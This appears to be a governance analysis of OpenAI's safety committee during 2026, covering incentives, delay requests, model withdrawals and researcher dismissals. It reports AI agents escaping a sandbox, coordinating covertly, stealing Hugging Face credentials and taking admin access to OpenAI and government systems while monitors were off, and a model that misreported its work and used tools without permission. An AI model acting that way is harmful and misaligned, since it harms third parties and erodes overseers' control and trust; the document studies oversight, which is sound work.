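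The last weak point is a warrant that will give the nonprofit an undisclosed number of additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect a 15-year target, but the nonprofit's existing stake gives it a more immediate reason to avoid a halt. The stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a halt that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the nonprofit about $10 billion. Committee members would not lose that money personally, and their duty to consider only the mission appears to forbid them from weighing the loss, since the nonprofit is itself a stockholder. But they would know how much of the nonprofit's charitable work depended on that money.

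By December 2026 Christiano's appointment was the clearest improvement. The removal right and the warrant appeared unchanged.

### Two formal requests for delay

Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed a release, and that nobody had pushed back.

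The committee has therefore used its veto. Kolter has a reason to present his committee as effective, but he described the two requests modestly. The members' more frequent practice of refusing to finish a review until they have the data may be more valuable, because it makes executives prove that a model is safe and lets them comply without the embarrassment of a refusal.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Executives may respect the committee, or the delays may have been too short to be worth contesting. The public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. Because Kolter testified before the verdict in May 2026, neither request can have been about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI dropped four months later.

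### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure of 2026 happened in July, during testing and before any release. Its AI agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Not For Private Gain's chronology begins on 12 May, when agents working on separate tasks were already exchanging messages on an improvised board. Staff noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

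About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They stole Hugging Face's credentials and copied some of its private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and only did so after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, had not been running on those evaluations.

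A veto over releases could not have prevented this, since OpenAI had not released the agents. But the committee also oversees safety practices during development, and it can require measures short of a halt. It could probably have required OpenAI to monitor every evaluation of a dangerous model, or to stop the tests in June. It isn't known, though, whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

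The intrusion intensified a dispute over how seriously OpenAI took preparedness. The head of safety systems had announced he was leaving days before the attack. Not For Private Gain described significant turnover among the company's safety staff and accused OpenAI of weakening the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company had published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and Europe. The Preparedness Framework calls for outside evaluation and stress tests, and it covers models OpenAI uses internally as well as released ones. The new policy applies mainly to released models and states that OpenAI "may" consult outsiders. OpenAI said that the older policy "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new one applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

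OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but California's AI safety law sets penalties for violating the weaker policy. Promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework depend much more on people inside OpenAI, and the committee is the obvious body to defend those promises.

The older policy was also out of date. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but had not revised it since April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's right to halt a model that met the thresholds. OpenAI was supposed to update the policy before any model reached a Critical capability, but it rated its coming model Astra as Critical for cyberattacks first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, announced new safeguards in response to Astra and the intrusion. The company was still choosing precautions for a Critical model after it had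 built one. In 2024 OpenAI had said the committee would approve its safety framework, so the committee may share responsibility for the delay.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made several decisions to slow down or go ahead in the second half of 2026. The committee's part in them is mostly unknown.

| Decision | Who explained it publicly | Committee's known role |
|---|---|---|
| Summer: pause some training and testing, then restart the largest training run on 28 August | OpenAI | Oversaw the Hugging Face investigation, but is not known to have ordered the pause |
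| By 11 September: release GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | None known |
| Late September: pause training of the most advanced models | OpenAI | None known |
| 28 September: drop GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems | None known |

Under OpenAI's procedures, senior management decides on the safeguards for a release and briefs the committee on the safety tests. The committee therefore probably had a chance to object to GPT-6 Astra. There is no public record of a vote or of any conditions the committee imposed.

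More is known about why OpenAI dropped the next model. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Jain told him that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (2026), she said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

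The known events are that researchers produced test results and a manager explained the decision to withdraw the model. Executives most likely made that decision on their own staff's advice. The committee may have influenced them without giving an order. They knew that it could refuse a model for faults outside the thresholds, such as these, and that Christiano had just joined it. They may have preferred to withdraw the model before anyone asked hard questions. If so, the veto worked as a deterrent, but only records of what the committee asked before 28 September could show that.

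Executives were also under other pressures. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had faced employee resignations, public warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents escaping their sandboxes. Altman had told staff that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival companies. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. News of the dropped model broke the day before AI executives, including Greg Brockman, were due at the White House. OpenAI had good reason to want to look careful that week, but Jain's account of the two faults is specific enough to suggest that the tests mattered too.

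Some of the pressure came from OpenAI's current staff. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October said that 394 employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Nearly the whole staff had opposed the board in November 2023, but now a sizeable group was organising for caution, which gave the committee potential support that the old board never had. But OpenAI employed thousands of people by then, so the signatories were probably less than a fifth of the staff. No published account shows that the petition changed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

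Regulators could also have influenced executives. A company that breaks its published safety policy risks penalties under California law, and the two attorneys general had the right to ask whether directors had put the mission first. Neither attorney general is known to have intervened over this model.

OpenAI may also have given up fairly little by dropping the model. Demand for GPT-6 Astra had strained its computing capacity so much that in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. OpenAI already expected later models to be more capable than GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), only about a month after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned launch. But GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI did give up something it could have sold.

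OpenAI kept to its stricter approach into the autumn, and in November it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its tougher requirements were slowing releases. It now monitored models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. With executives publicly in favour of restraint, the committee had less need to use its veto. There is still no publicly known case of the committee wanting to stop a model that the chief executive was determined to release.

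### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

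About a week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such work at the time and that Korbak had tried to follow them. He had reportedly learned that the company objected to how he communicated with METR.

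Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to end that access, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about new models that were harder to monitor.

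The researchers were defending their reputations, and their account confirms some of the facts behind OpenAI's complaint, including that Wang opened a sensitive email and Balesni shared material with outsiders. Whether they acted with permission and whether the lapses justified dismissal remain in dispute. People outside the company can't settle those questions without the evidence from its investigation.

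The dismissals also tested the committee, whatever the merits of each case. The committee was supposed to be overseeing the Hugging Face investigation, and the company had just fired the employee who dealt with METR on technical questions. It isn't known whether anyone consulted the committee first. It may have no say over dismissals, depending on the unpublished documents. But its authority over safety practices would probably let it require clear written rules for working with outside evaluators, which Korbak and colleagues asked for. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company, and not to make its models any harder to monitor.

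They warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That would hurt the committee, because part-time directors depend on employees to tell them when something is going wrong. If researchers keep their doubts to themselves, the committee may approve a model it would otherwise have refused.

The committee is not known to have replied publicly, but OpenAI did act on one of the requests. In mid-November it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR and three other organisations to work inside the company. Altman had promised this kind of access on 12 September, before the dismissals, so the letter may have made no difference. The assessors can publish their findings independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The assessors could tell the committee about problems that employees are afraid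 to raise.
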